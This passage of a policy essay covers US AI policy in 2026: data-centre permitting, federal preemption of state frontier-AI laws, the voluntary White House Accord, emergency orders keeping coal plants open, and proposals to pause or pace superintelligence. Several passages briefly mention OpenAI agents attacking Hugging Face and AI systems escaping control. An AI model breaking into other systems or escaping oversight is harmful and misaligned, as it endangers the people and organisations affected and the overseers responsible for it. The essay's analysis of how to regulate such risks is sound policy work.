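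Many data centres also need few federal permits to begin with. A company that builds on private land without federal money may never face a NEPA review. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that dozens of projects have avoided permits under the Clean Water Act because a court narrowed the law's scope, a change that Trump's order did not cause.

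Local opposition is a bigger obstacle in many places. The New Republic cites counts showing that more than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026, and that at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, were interrupted in the first quarter alone. A president cannot simply repeal a county's zoning rules. He can offer federal land, but participants in a RAND workshop found that opposition and lawsuits at a federally approved site could themselves become a security problem. Projects can also run short of money. Kimani describes banks struggling for more than six months to sell the debt for two sites of Stargate, the data-centre venture led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

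The case for construction reform is strongest for power lines and power plants, which data centres are waiting for and which often do need federal approval. A law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 may therefore do more than his order. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the law changes reviews under three environmental statutes, gives opponents less time to sue, limits who may sue, and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Trump defended it by pointing out that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States had opened one. New data centres must also have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own supply, so a type of condition that Biden had set for federal sites now applies much more widely.

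Critics such as Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, call the law a major rollback of environmental protection. People who live near these projects would bear much of the harm. *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) reports, for instance, that in July the administration moved to exempt data-centre power plants from acid-rain rules. Such harm is a real drawback of going faster, but it is quite different from the danger of losing control of an AI system, and someone who accepts more acid rain for the sake of national leadership has not thereby accepted less thorough testing of AI models.

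### The campaign against state AI laws

The administration has applied the same reasoning to models. In July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, which calls itself "our roadmap to victory" in the AI race, in the copy posted by the blogger Chiang. The plan recommends removing regulations, reviewing past actions of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and considering a state's attitude to AI when distributing federal funds, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy. It also supports evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work, so the administration evidently regarded only legally required safety work as an obstacle.

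Few federal rules apply to frontier models, so the main targets of deregulation were state laws. Preemption, by which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, would remove many of them at once. Congress rejected the simplest version, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to do part of this himself. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the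 FTC can preempt state law on their own authority.

EPIC's objection is strong, because preemption normally requires a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. But a government can get results from a lawsuit without winning it. After the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Colorado may have had its own reasons, but other states will have noticed that the change followed the lawsuit.

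### Preemption after the midterms

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on those developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

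In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the bill's federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so states could keep any stricter laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

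The new majority can block preemption far more easily than it can pass a law of its own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto if every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore predicts that state laws will remain the baseline, and describes gridlock as a real possibility. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress towards a light federal law that deals with the main concerns.

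The case for a single national standard is stronger than its history suggests. A system that escapes control in California can do damage in Ohio, and even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the same panel that conflicting state definitions would burden smaller firms most. But if Congress removed the state laws first and then failed to agree on a replacement, the country would have neither state rules nor a national standard.

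### What the state laws cost a frontier developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits.

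The industry's main estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from CCIA, a tech trade group, which calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if companies adopt AI faster, and the calculation rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025, and doesn't isolate the cost of the few laws on frontier models.

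Suppose a developer employs 50 people at $400,000 each to publish a framework and report incidents, which is probably more than the work requires. That would cost roughly $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level above which California's main duties apply. For the largest developers the amount is trivial, equal to 0.02% of the planned investment at Paducah. Audits would add to the cost, as would more states with different forms, but the total would have to grow enormously before it affected how many chips these companies could buy.

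The time that regulation takes could matter more than the money it costs, but neither the Californian nor the New York law makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. The Trump administration has proposed the longest wait of any of these governments. Its June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The scheme's details are confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot judge how much the reviews delay developers or how much danger they detect.

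The effect of a month's review on the American lead depends on what the developer does during that month. If it keeps training the next model, every release comes a month late, and a six-month lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If the whole company stops for each review, the delays add up. A developer that used to finish a model every six months would now need seven, and a rival that started six months behind and kept up the old pace would catch up after six models, or three and a half years. A law that requires checks before release but lets research continue would therefore reduce the lead only slightly, though it would miss dangers that appear during training or internal use.

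The reporting duties in California and New York are minor compared with the delays developers have imposed on themselves. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Meta held back its Muse model for months. Advocates of deregulation have a stronger argument about laws that may come later, such as licensing or broad liability, which could be far more burdensome. That is a reason to oppose those laws if they are badly designed, but it doesn't show that the present ones are causing the United States to lose the race.

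### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump took a voluntary approach to AI safety by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general.

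Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and preventing them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and repairs any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

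Much of this was not new. Many developers already had safety teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators. The bigger change was in the administration's position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that its officials had distrusted outside safety evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement in which many supporters want AI development to slow down.

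Nobody can enforce the Accord because it isn't a statute, a regulation or a licence condition. It gives no agency the power to inspect companies and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might be able to treat it as deception if a company falsely told its customers that an auditor had approved its controls, but a company that openly dropped its audits would break no law. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) adds only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

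The companies had few results to show by early December. Besides hiring an auditor, each had agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team and announce how it would introduce the controls. CNA reports that each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. These are steps towards oversight, but it is too early to know whether the audits will be any good.

### Can the companies police themselves?

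Supporters of self-regulation can point out that developers know their systems far better than any legislator, and can change a test within a week when a new danger appears. Six companies signed the Accord in one afternoon, while Congress has spent more than a year arguing about preemption. Companies also have reasons to be careful, because an agent that broke into a hospital's computers would lose them customers and bring lawsuits. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to.

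But OpenAI also missed the warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it had been under various voluntary commitments since 2023, when Biden negotiated the first set. Companies also bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, and competition penalises the careful ones. A signatory that spends two months on an audit falls behind those that spend a week, and it can't make them wait under the Accord. A binding rule would remove this disadvantage among American companies, though not against Chinese ones.

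Another weakness of the audits is that each company hires its own auditor. Listed companies also choose the firms that check their accounts, but the law sets standards for those audits, a public body inspects the auditors, and investors can sue over false accounts. Under the Accord, the companies will meet to write their own standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may themselves raise antitrust problems, which a law could settle by stating what competitors may agree on. California has begun to provide some of the missing oversight, with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

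The companies wrote in the Accord that they are committed to these controls "regardless of whether this is required". If they mean it, a law with the same four duties would require little more of them than paperwork, and would mainly affect developers that didn't sign or later changed their minds. The companies could reasonably worry that Congress would write today's tests into law just as newer models make them outdated. A statute could avoid this by requiring independent audits and prompt reports while leaving the choice of tests to a technical agency that can update them.

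## Emergency powers as a way to build faster

Permitting reform and preemption are slow because Congress has to agree on them and courts have to uphold them. A president can declare an emergency instead. Emergency laws let officials act before answering objections, sometimes without a hearing. The Trump administration has used these laws mainly on electricity, which many planned data centres are waiting for.

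### What a declaration allows

When the president declares a national emergency, the only powers he gains are those Congress has written into many statutes, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires him to name the provisions he wants to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution.

Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grist reports that he told agencies to use whatever emergency powers they had to increase energy production, specifically from fossil fuels. Executive Order 14262, on the electric grid, followed in April. National Law Review quotes its policy that the grid "must utilize all available power generation resources". The order also required the Department of Energy to find ways to keep critical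 power plants open and to stop any plant larger than 50 megawatts from leaving the grid.

AI is part of the justification. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has cited "unprecedented energy demand", according to POWER's *Federal Grid Interventions Enter a Second Phase as DOE Extends Emergency Orders* (2025). Grist reports that his department counted data centres' need for power as part of the emergency when it stopped a coal plant in Michigan from closing.

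Three laws matter most for electricity:

| Law | Who must find that there is an emergency | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The energy secretary, unless the country is at war | Ordering power plants to run and grid facilities to connect |
| Defense Production Act, section 303 | The president, if he wants to waive the usual conditions | Buying or subsidising goods that national defence requires |
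| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | Blocking or restricting transactions that involve foreign interests |

Trump's declaration doesn't by itself allow the department to keep a plant open, because Section 202(c) has its own test. The energy secretary must find that there is an emergency of the kind that section describes, and a court can check whether he was right.

### The J.H. Campbell plant

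The J.H. Campbell plant is a 64-year-old coal-fired power station on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan that can produce about 1,420 megawatts, though some sources give 1,560. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant early, and Michigan's utility regulator approved the plan in 2022, according to WVPE's *Trump administration issues third order to keep west Michigan coal plant* (2025). An environmental group told WVPE that the closure should have saved customers $600 million by 2040. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) reports that the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars to replace the plant's output with renewable energy and a gas-fired plant.

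On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy to keep the plant available for 90 days. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

Section 202(c) suits a government that wants to move fast. The secretary can issue an order without notice or a hearing. A plant's owner who has to break an environmental law to obey the order can't be prosecuted or sued for it. An order that conflicts with environmental rules expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as he thinks necessary.

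He has renewed the Campbell order, originally set to last 90 days, six times. The Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), issued in August 2026, lists five earlier orders. A seventh order followed in November and runs until 12 February 2027, by which time the emergency will have lasted 630 days.

The usual figure for the net cost is $259 million up to 30 June 2026, after the plant had earned $239 million in the regional electricity market, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Market revenue therefore covered slightly less than half the cost of complying. Michigan's attorney general gave a higher figure of $295 million in September, according to Michigan Public's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026). The two figures are probably compatible, since environmental groups put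 the cost at more than $600,000 a day, which would add about $36 million over two more months.

Electricity customers are likely to pay most of this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade, has spread the cost across the Midwestern grid region. Consumers Energy wants to recover the $259 million from customers in Michigan and 10 other states, a claim FERC has not yet settled. In October FERC rejected a recovery plan for another plant the department had kept open, Centralia in Washington state, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). A data-centre company would pay only its share as a customer, and only if it is in the region.

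The order could also harm the health of people near the plant. The Environmental Defense Fund, which joined the lawsuit against the order, estimates that the extra pollution could contribute to about 100 new cases of asthma among the 3,000 people who live nearby.

### How many emergencies?

Before 2025 the department rarely used section 202(c). National Law Review counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold. The Congressional Research Service counted 20 events between 2000 and June 2025, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). Orders and events are different measures, but both counts average less than one a year.

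The published totals since then range from 13 to 61, mostly because people count different things at different times. Canary Media counted only orders that kept retiring plants open, and found 13 over about a year. POWER counted 43 between May 2025 and 2 April 2026, including renewals and brief orders for heatwaves and storms. National Law Review later put the total at 61. The total appears to be higher by now, based on the department's numbering. Its last order in March 2026 was number 21 for the year, and the November order for Campbell was number 51. If each number stands for one order, the department issued 30 more orders over that period, which would bring POWER's total to about 73.

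Renewals account for much of the increase, so the number of plants is a better measure of the policy's reach. By September 2026 the department had stopped seven plants from closing.

### Michigan v. Department of Energy

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on 11 September 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard relied on the text of section 202(c), the structure of the statute around it, and the history of electricity regulation.

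The department's best argument was the text, which lists, apart from war, a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or power plants, a shortage of fuel or water, and "other causes". These are causes of an emergency, so there must still be an emergency. Without that requirement, the list could cover almost any tight market. The judges used dictionaries to conclude that "emergency" means a situation that demands immediate action.

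The structure of section 202 also counted against the department. Section 202(a) encourages states and utilities to coordinate their electricity supplies voluntarily. Under 202(b), FERC can force a plant to connect and sell power, but only if a state or utility requests it. Pillard treated 202(c), the last of the three, as a last resort. If the department could use 202(c) for ordinary planning problems, it would never need to wait for the request that 202(b) requires.

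The states have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century. Historically, the federal government used section 202(c) for brief crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. Benesch, a law firm, points out that in 1981 the department itself defined an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity and denied that its power could replace "prudent utility planning".

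The court therefore required the department to identify a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action, and to show why it must act itself instead of leaving the matter to the state. Its case for Campbell did neither. The department had cited a national reliability assessment and the results of an auction held by MISO, the regional grid operator, but the assessment found adequate resources for peak demand and the auction had secured enough capacity for the summer. The judges held that the "mere possibility" of a shortfall wasn't enough. They found the department's later argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, even weaker, because states and grid operators routinely plan that far ahead.

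The ruling still lets the department act in real emergencies, including foreseeable ones. In one of the court's examples, the department could step in if a deteriorating nuclear plant would cause a serious outage in three years unless somebody acted now, and the state could not or would not act. FOX 2 Detroit's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* quotes the judges as writing that the department could also have stepped in in Michigan if it had found "a concrete supply issue beyond the state's competency" that was likely to cause a blackout in a particular area. Trump's declaration of an energy emergency also remains in force, since the court decided only what section 202(c) permits.

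### The plant is still open

On 26 October the department asked the court to reconsider, arguing that section 202(c) doesn't require it to defer to the states (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, complaining that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused on 4 December (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government normally has 90 days from such a refusal to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which would give it until early March 2027.

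Meanwhile, the department had issued its seventh Campbell order in mid-November. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes this as defiance, but the court cancelled only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and the challenges to later orders were still pending. The department also cited new evidence, a report on the Arctic cold of early 2026. Still, the seventh order keeps the same plant open under the same section, and it would have to meet the same two conditions.

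Emergency powers can therefore get results even when their use is unlawful. The ruling came nearly 16 months after the department issued a three-month order, and nobody can now undo the emissions or recover the money. Consumers Energy has little reason to resist, because section 202(c) protects a company that complies even if a court later sets the order aside. But the legal uncertainty makes these orders a poor basis for long-term investment. A company that wants to run a data centre for 20 years can't plan around a power plant whose permission to operate expires every 90 days and could be overturned in court.

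The ruling could also affect the other plants, whose cases involve similar legal arguments. Courts had put those cases on hold until the Campbell decision, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*.

### The October order that reached data centres

The department's use of section 202(c) on 13 October 2026 looks much more traditional. Warm autumn weather was raising demand while many power plants were offline for planned maintenance. The four-day order covered PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. It let PJM decide which plants had to run and how much they had to produce, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. PJM could also switch data centres and other large customers to their own backup generators if necessary, according to UA.News' *US DOE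 allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

Unlike the first Campbell order, this one was limited to a specific grid, a specific cause and a few days, so it would probably have a better chance in court. A judge might still ask why PJM and the states couldn't manage alone.

It also treated AI differently. In Michigan, the need to power data centres was a reason to produce more electricity for the grid, while in the PJM region data centres were large customers that might have to stop using the grid so that homes and hospitals could keep their supply. They could keep computing if their generators worked, but their owners might have to burn their own fuel.

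### Paying for new equipment

Section 202(c) can keep an old plant running, but it provides no money for new ones. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, can help fund them. Section 303 of the act lets the president buy equipment, promise to buy it later, or subsidise factories that make it. He normally has to find that the goods are essential to national defence, that industry won't supply them in time without help, and that federal support is the most cost-effective way to get them. He also has to notify Congress, which must approve support above $50 million for any one shortage. He can waive these requirements during a national emergency.

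In April 2026 Trump issued five determinations under the Act for energy supplies and waived requirements of this kind. The waivers remove paperwork and some of Congress's control, but Congress still has to provide the money. Federal spending on power has also been modest by the industry's standards. In June, for example, the administration announced a plan to spend nearly $700 million on coal-fired plants and coal exports, according to CBS News. That is less than 1% of the planned investment in the Paducah data-centre campus, and the coal exports would not help power American data centres.

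A promise to buy equipment could do more than a subsidy of the same size. Suppose a new turbine factory costs $500 million. It will bring in $800 million if the AI boom lasts and $200 million if it doesn't, and the manufacturer gives the boom a 40% chance of lasting. The expected revenue is $440 million, so the manufacturer won't build. If the government guarantees sales of at least $400 million, the expected revenue rises to $560 million and the manufacturer builds. The guarantee's expected cost is $120 million, and the government pays nothing if the boom lasts.

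This is a much better use of emergency law than keeping Campbell open, because it deals with equipment that new power plants are waiting for. But the factory and the plants that use its turbines would take years to build, so the investment would help little in a race that ends in 2028. Without the usual finding on cost-effectiveness, officials could also spend the money on industries they like instead of on scarce equipment.

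### An emergency that may slow building

On 26 August 2026, Trump declared another national emergency, in Executive Order 14421, over foreign-made equipment in the power grid. The concern is that a hostile state could shut the equipment down through hidden access or faulty software. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), the order describes an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the International Emergency Economic Powers Act's term for threats that justify restricting foreign transactions.

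Under the order, the Department of Energy can now ban the purchase or installation of equipment linked to certain foreign entities, or allow it under conditions such as monitoring. It can also set conditions for equipment already in use. The order extends to software, maintenance and remote access, but it does not impose a general ban on foreign equipment. Purchases made before the order are mostly protected. The department began asking companies in September how the rules should work.

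The administration justified this order partly by AI's need for reliable power, but the order could delay some data centres. Suppose a developer has ordered a foreign transformer due in two years. If the department bans it and an American replacement takes three, the data centre opens a year late, unless something else is holding it up for longer. Even the possibility of a ban may make developers wait until they know the rules.

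The order could still be worthwhile, because a government that fears AI-driven hacking should want to know who can switch off its transformers. It helps with preparedness but slows building somewhat, while the Campbell orders are supposed to speed building up. The term "energy emergency" covers both, so we can't tell from it whether a measure will make building faster.

### Is the shortage an emergency?

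The best argument for the coal-plant orders is that a company can build a data centre faster than anyone can build the power plants and lines to supply it. Closing an old plant is also hard to undo, because its workers find other jobs and its coal contracts end. Keeping the plant open for a few more months gives planners time to find out whether they have underestimated demand. Michigan's regulators approved the Campbell closure in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and could hardly have foreseen the AI boom that followed.

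A July 2025 Department of Energy report, cited by POWER, projected that 104 gigawatts of generation that operators can turn on when needed could retire by 2030, while only 22 gigawatts of new firm capacity would replace it. Blackouts could then become 100 times as common. But the department also found that the risk of outages would rise by a factor of 34 even if no plant retired. If that model is right, keeping old plants open is at best a partial remedy, and the country mostly needs new ones. In April 2026 the orders were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts open, or 4% of the 104 gigawatts that could retire.

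The argument that the emergency is sudden is weaker. The regional auction that secured enough power for the summer of 2025 took place well after the AI boom had begun. Mondaq reports that opponents told the court the regions concerned had adequate capacity until at least May 2027. Canary Media quotes Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, who compared the situation at the hearing to seeing a red light ahead, when a driver would use the ordinary brake before the emergency brake. Advocates could answer that ordinary measures may be too slow. That may be true of some states, but under the court's test the department would have to say which ones and why.

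One can also ask whether Campbell was worth its price as insurance against blackouts. If each megawatt-hour that customers need and don't get costs them $10,000, the plant would have to prevent 25,900 megawatt-hours of blackouts to justify the $259 million. It would have to run at full power for about 18 hours when there would otherwise have been blackouts. American planners usually aim for a grid that runs short on only about one day in ten years, so 18 hours in 13 months is a lot, unless the Midwest's grid had become far less reliable than its operator believed. Wright claims that plants such as Campbell have prevented blackouts and likely saved lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence that Campbell has ever been needed to avoid a blackout.

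The orders may also discourage new supply. Investors build power plants when they expect a shortage to raise prices. If they think the federal government will keep old plants running at customers' expense, they expect lower prices and build less. The D.C. Circuit warned of this effect. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supported the challengers, calls the orders a sharp escalation of federal intervention in ordinary planning and markets. Klass and Owen contrast them with federal policy during the world wars, when the government built new electricity supplies and laid the foundations of an integrated grid run by expert agencies. In their view, the current orders prop up old technology and give the president power that Congress meant FERC to have.

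The policy on wind power is the hardest part to reconcile with a shortage. Grist reports that by mid-August 2026 the administration had committed to pay companies about $4 billion to stop offshore wind projects that could have powered more than 15 million homes. Officials reply that wind is unreliable, and that people need power on cold nights when the air is still. That is a good reason not to count a wind farm as equal to a coal plant of the same size, but it doesn't justify paying billions of dollars for less electricity, because wind saves fuel and reduces the number of hours when the grid is short of power.

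It is difficult to defend both the coal orders and the wind payments with the same emergency. Officials might also object that the wind farms would have opened too late to help. That objection works only if the emergency is about the next winter or two, and the department would then need specific evidence of a shortfall in those winters. If the emergency covers the next five years, as the department told the court, some of the wind farms could have helped.

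### How much of the power reaches frontier AI?

The plants the department has kept open feed the regional grid, which serves homes, factories, shops and data centres. None of them has to sell its power to an AI company. More than a quarter of the 4.4 gigawatts comes from plants in Washington state and Colorado, on the western grid, which can send little power to the east.

By a rough calculation, frontier AI could get only a small share of the extra power. Suppose data centres use 10% of the electricity in these regions and frontier developers use a quarter of that. If the extra power is divided the same way, frontier AI would get 2.5% of it, or about 110 megawatts. The planned campus at Paducah would need many times as much.

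This may be too pessimistic, because the customers waiting for power aren't average ones. If a grid has enough power for everybody except a new data centre, another gigawatt could let that data centre connect, and almost all the benefit would go to AI. In that case, 4.4 gigawatts would supply more than two campuses the size of Paducah. But to approve a new connection, a grid operator needs capacity it can count on for years. The Campbell orders don't provide this, and the D.C. Circuit described the plant as walled off from "planning and market frameworks". So the orders may slightly reduce the risk of blackouts for existing data centres, but they do little to help new ones connect.

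The backup generators in the October order may be more useful to AI. The administration estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation is available nationwide, about eight times the capacity of the plants it was holding open in April. A grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year. If data centres agreed to run on their own generators during those hours, the grid could connect more of them without waiting for new power plants. Many backup generators burn diesel, so this would cause some pollution, though only for short periods.

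PJM proposed a similar arrangement. Large customers could have connected without bringing new capacity if they agreed to reduce their use of the grid before an emergency. T&D World reports that FERC rejected the proposal in October because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail prices and appeared to discriminate against large customers. FERC did approve a registry of customers that need 50 megawatts or more, which should help PJM plan for them. A government that wants to power data centres sooner could work with the states on a lawful version of PJM's plan. Agreeing on one would take longer than signing an emergency order, but developers could rely on it for more than 90 days.

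## Pauses, pacing agreements and keeping options open

A government that decides against racing still has to deal with companies and rivals that want to race. It could ban superintelligence, agree with other countries to develop AI more slowly, prepare for a slowdown without starting one, or spend public money on something other than superintelligence. Of these options, a ban needs the most cooperation from rivals, while a change in spending needs none but does the least to reduce the danger.

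### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. The first supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

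The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes the prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. His reason is that developers themselves see a significant chance that the technology will cause human extinction. This fairly describes the first condition, which resembles the rule that a company must show a drug is safe before selling it. But drug companies know what kind of trial they have to run, whereas nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that a superintelligence is controllable. The ban could therefore stay in place however much alignment improved.

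The second condition goes further than a safety rule, because the public could reject a system that every scientist considered safe. The statement leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met and how large a majority would count as strong buy-in.

A legislature would also have to decide what to ban. Developers cannot tell before training whether a model will be far better than humans at nearly all tasks, so a law against finished superintelligence would apply too late. The law would have to forbid something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size. If only one country passed it, developers elsewhere would continue working towards superintelligence.

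### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at MIRI, proposes a treaty meant to solve both problems. It estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. It therefore proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state.

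Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit, so nobody could legally train an equally capable model by the same methods. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

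Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. If each chip achieves half that in practice, 16 would need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations and two years for one of 10^24. A single small unmonitored cluster would therefore not be much of a threat at first.

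The treaty would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project by other means, which again raises the dangers of sabotage between nuclear powers. Sanctions may work against a small country, but if China or the United States broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to respond.

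Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and hurt financial markets. They defend it against several objections:

- *Why not wait until the danger is closer?* Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would need much more intrusive inspections.
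- *Couldn't a short pause be enough, if AI does the alignment research?* Early AI researchers may be unable to solve the problem, and people may be unable to trust their answers.
- *Wouldn't a global system for tracking chips and researchers help dictators?* It could, but a controlled superintelligence might put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

The last reply compares the treaty with the worst result of a race, but a government could also compare it with careful national regulation. Still, the surveillance is narrower than it may sound, because it would cover chips that few people own and probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

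Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that voluntary halts lead to toothless treaties. This treaty does provide for enforcement on paper, but neither government has shown any wish to sign it. Its drafters concede this, and propose to start with transparency measures and add restrictions as leaders become more worried. They expect the full halt to last as long as alignment requires, possibly decades. During that time, leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might be tempted to leave the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

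### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers made a much milder proposal on 28 July 2026, days after news of the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

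The letter argues that automated research might soon move too fast for people to understand and control the results, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

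The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Because the employee totals include sales and office staff, these percentages understate support among researchers, but they don't show that most researchers agreed.

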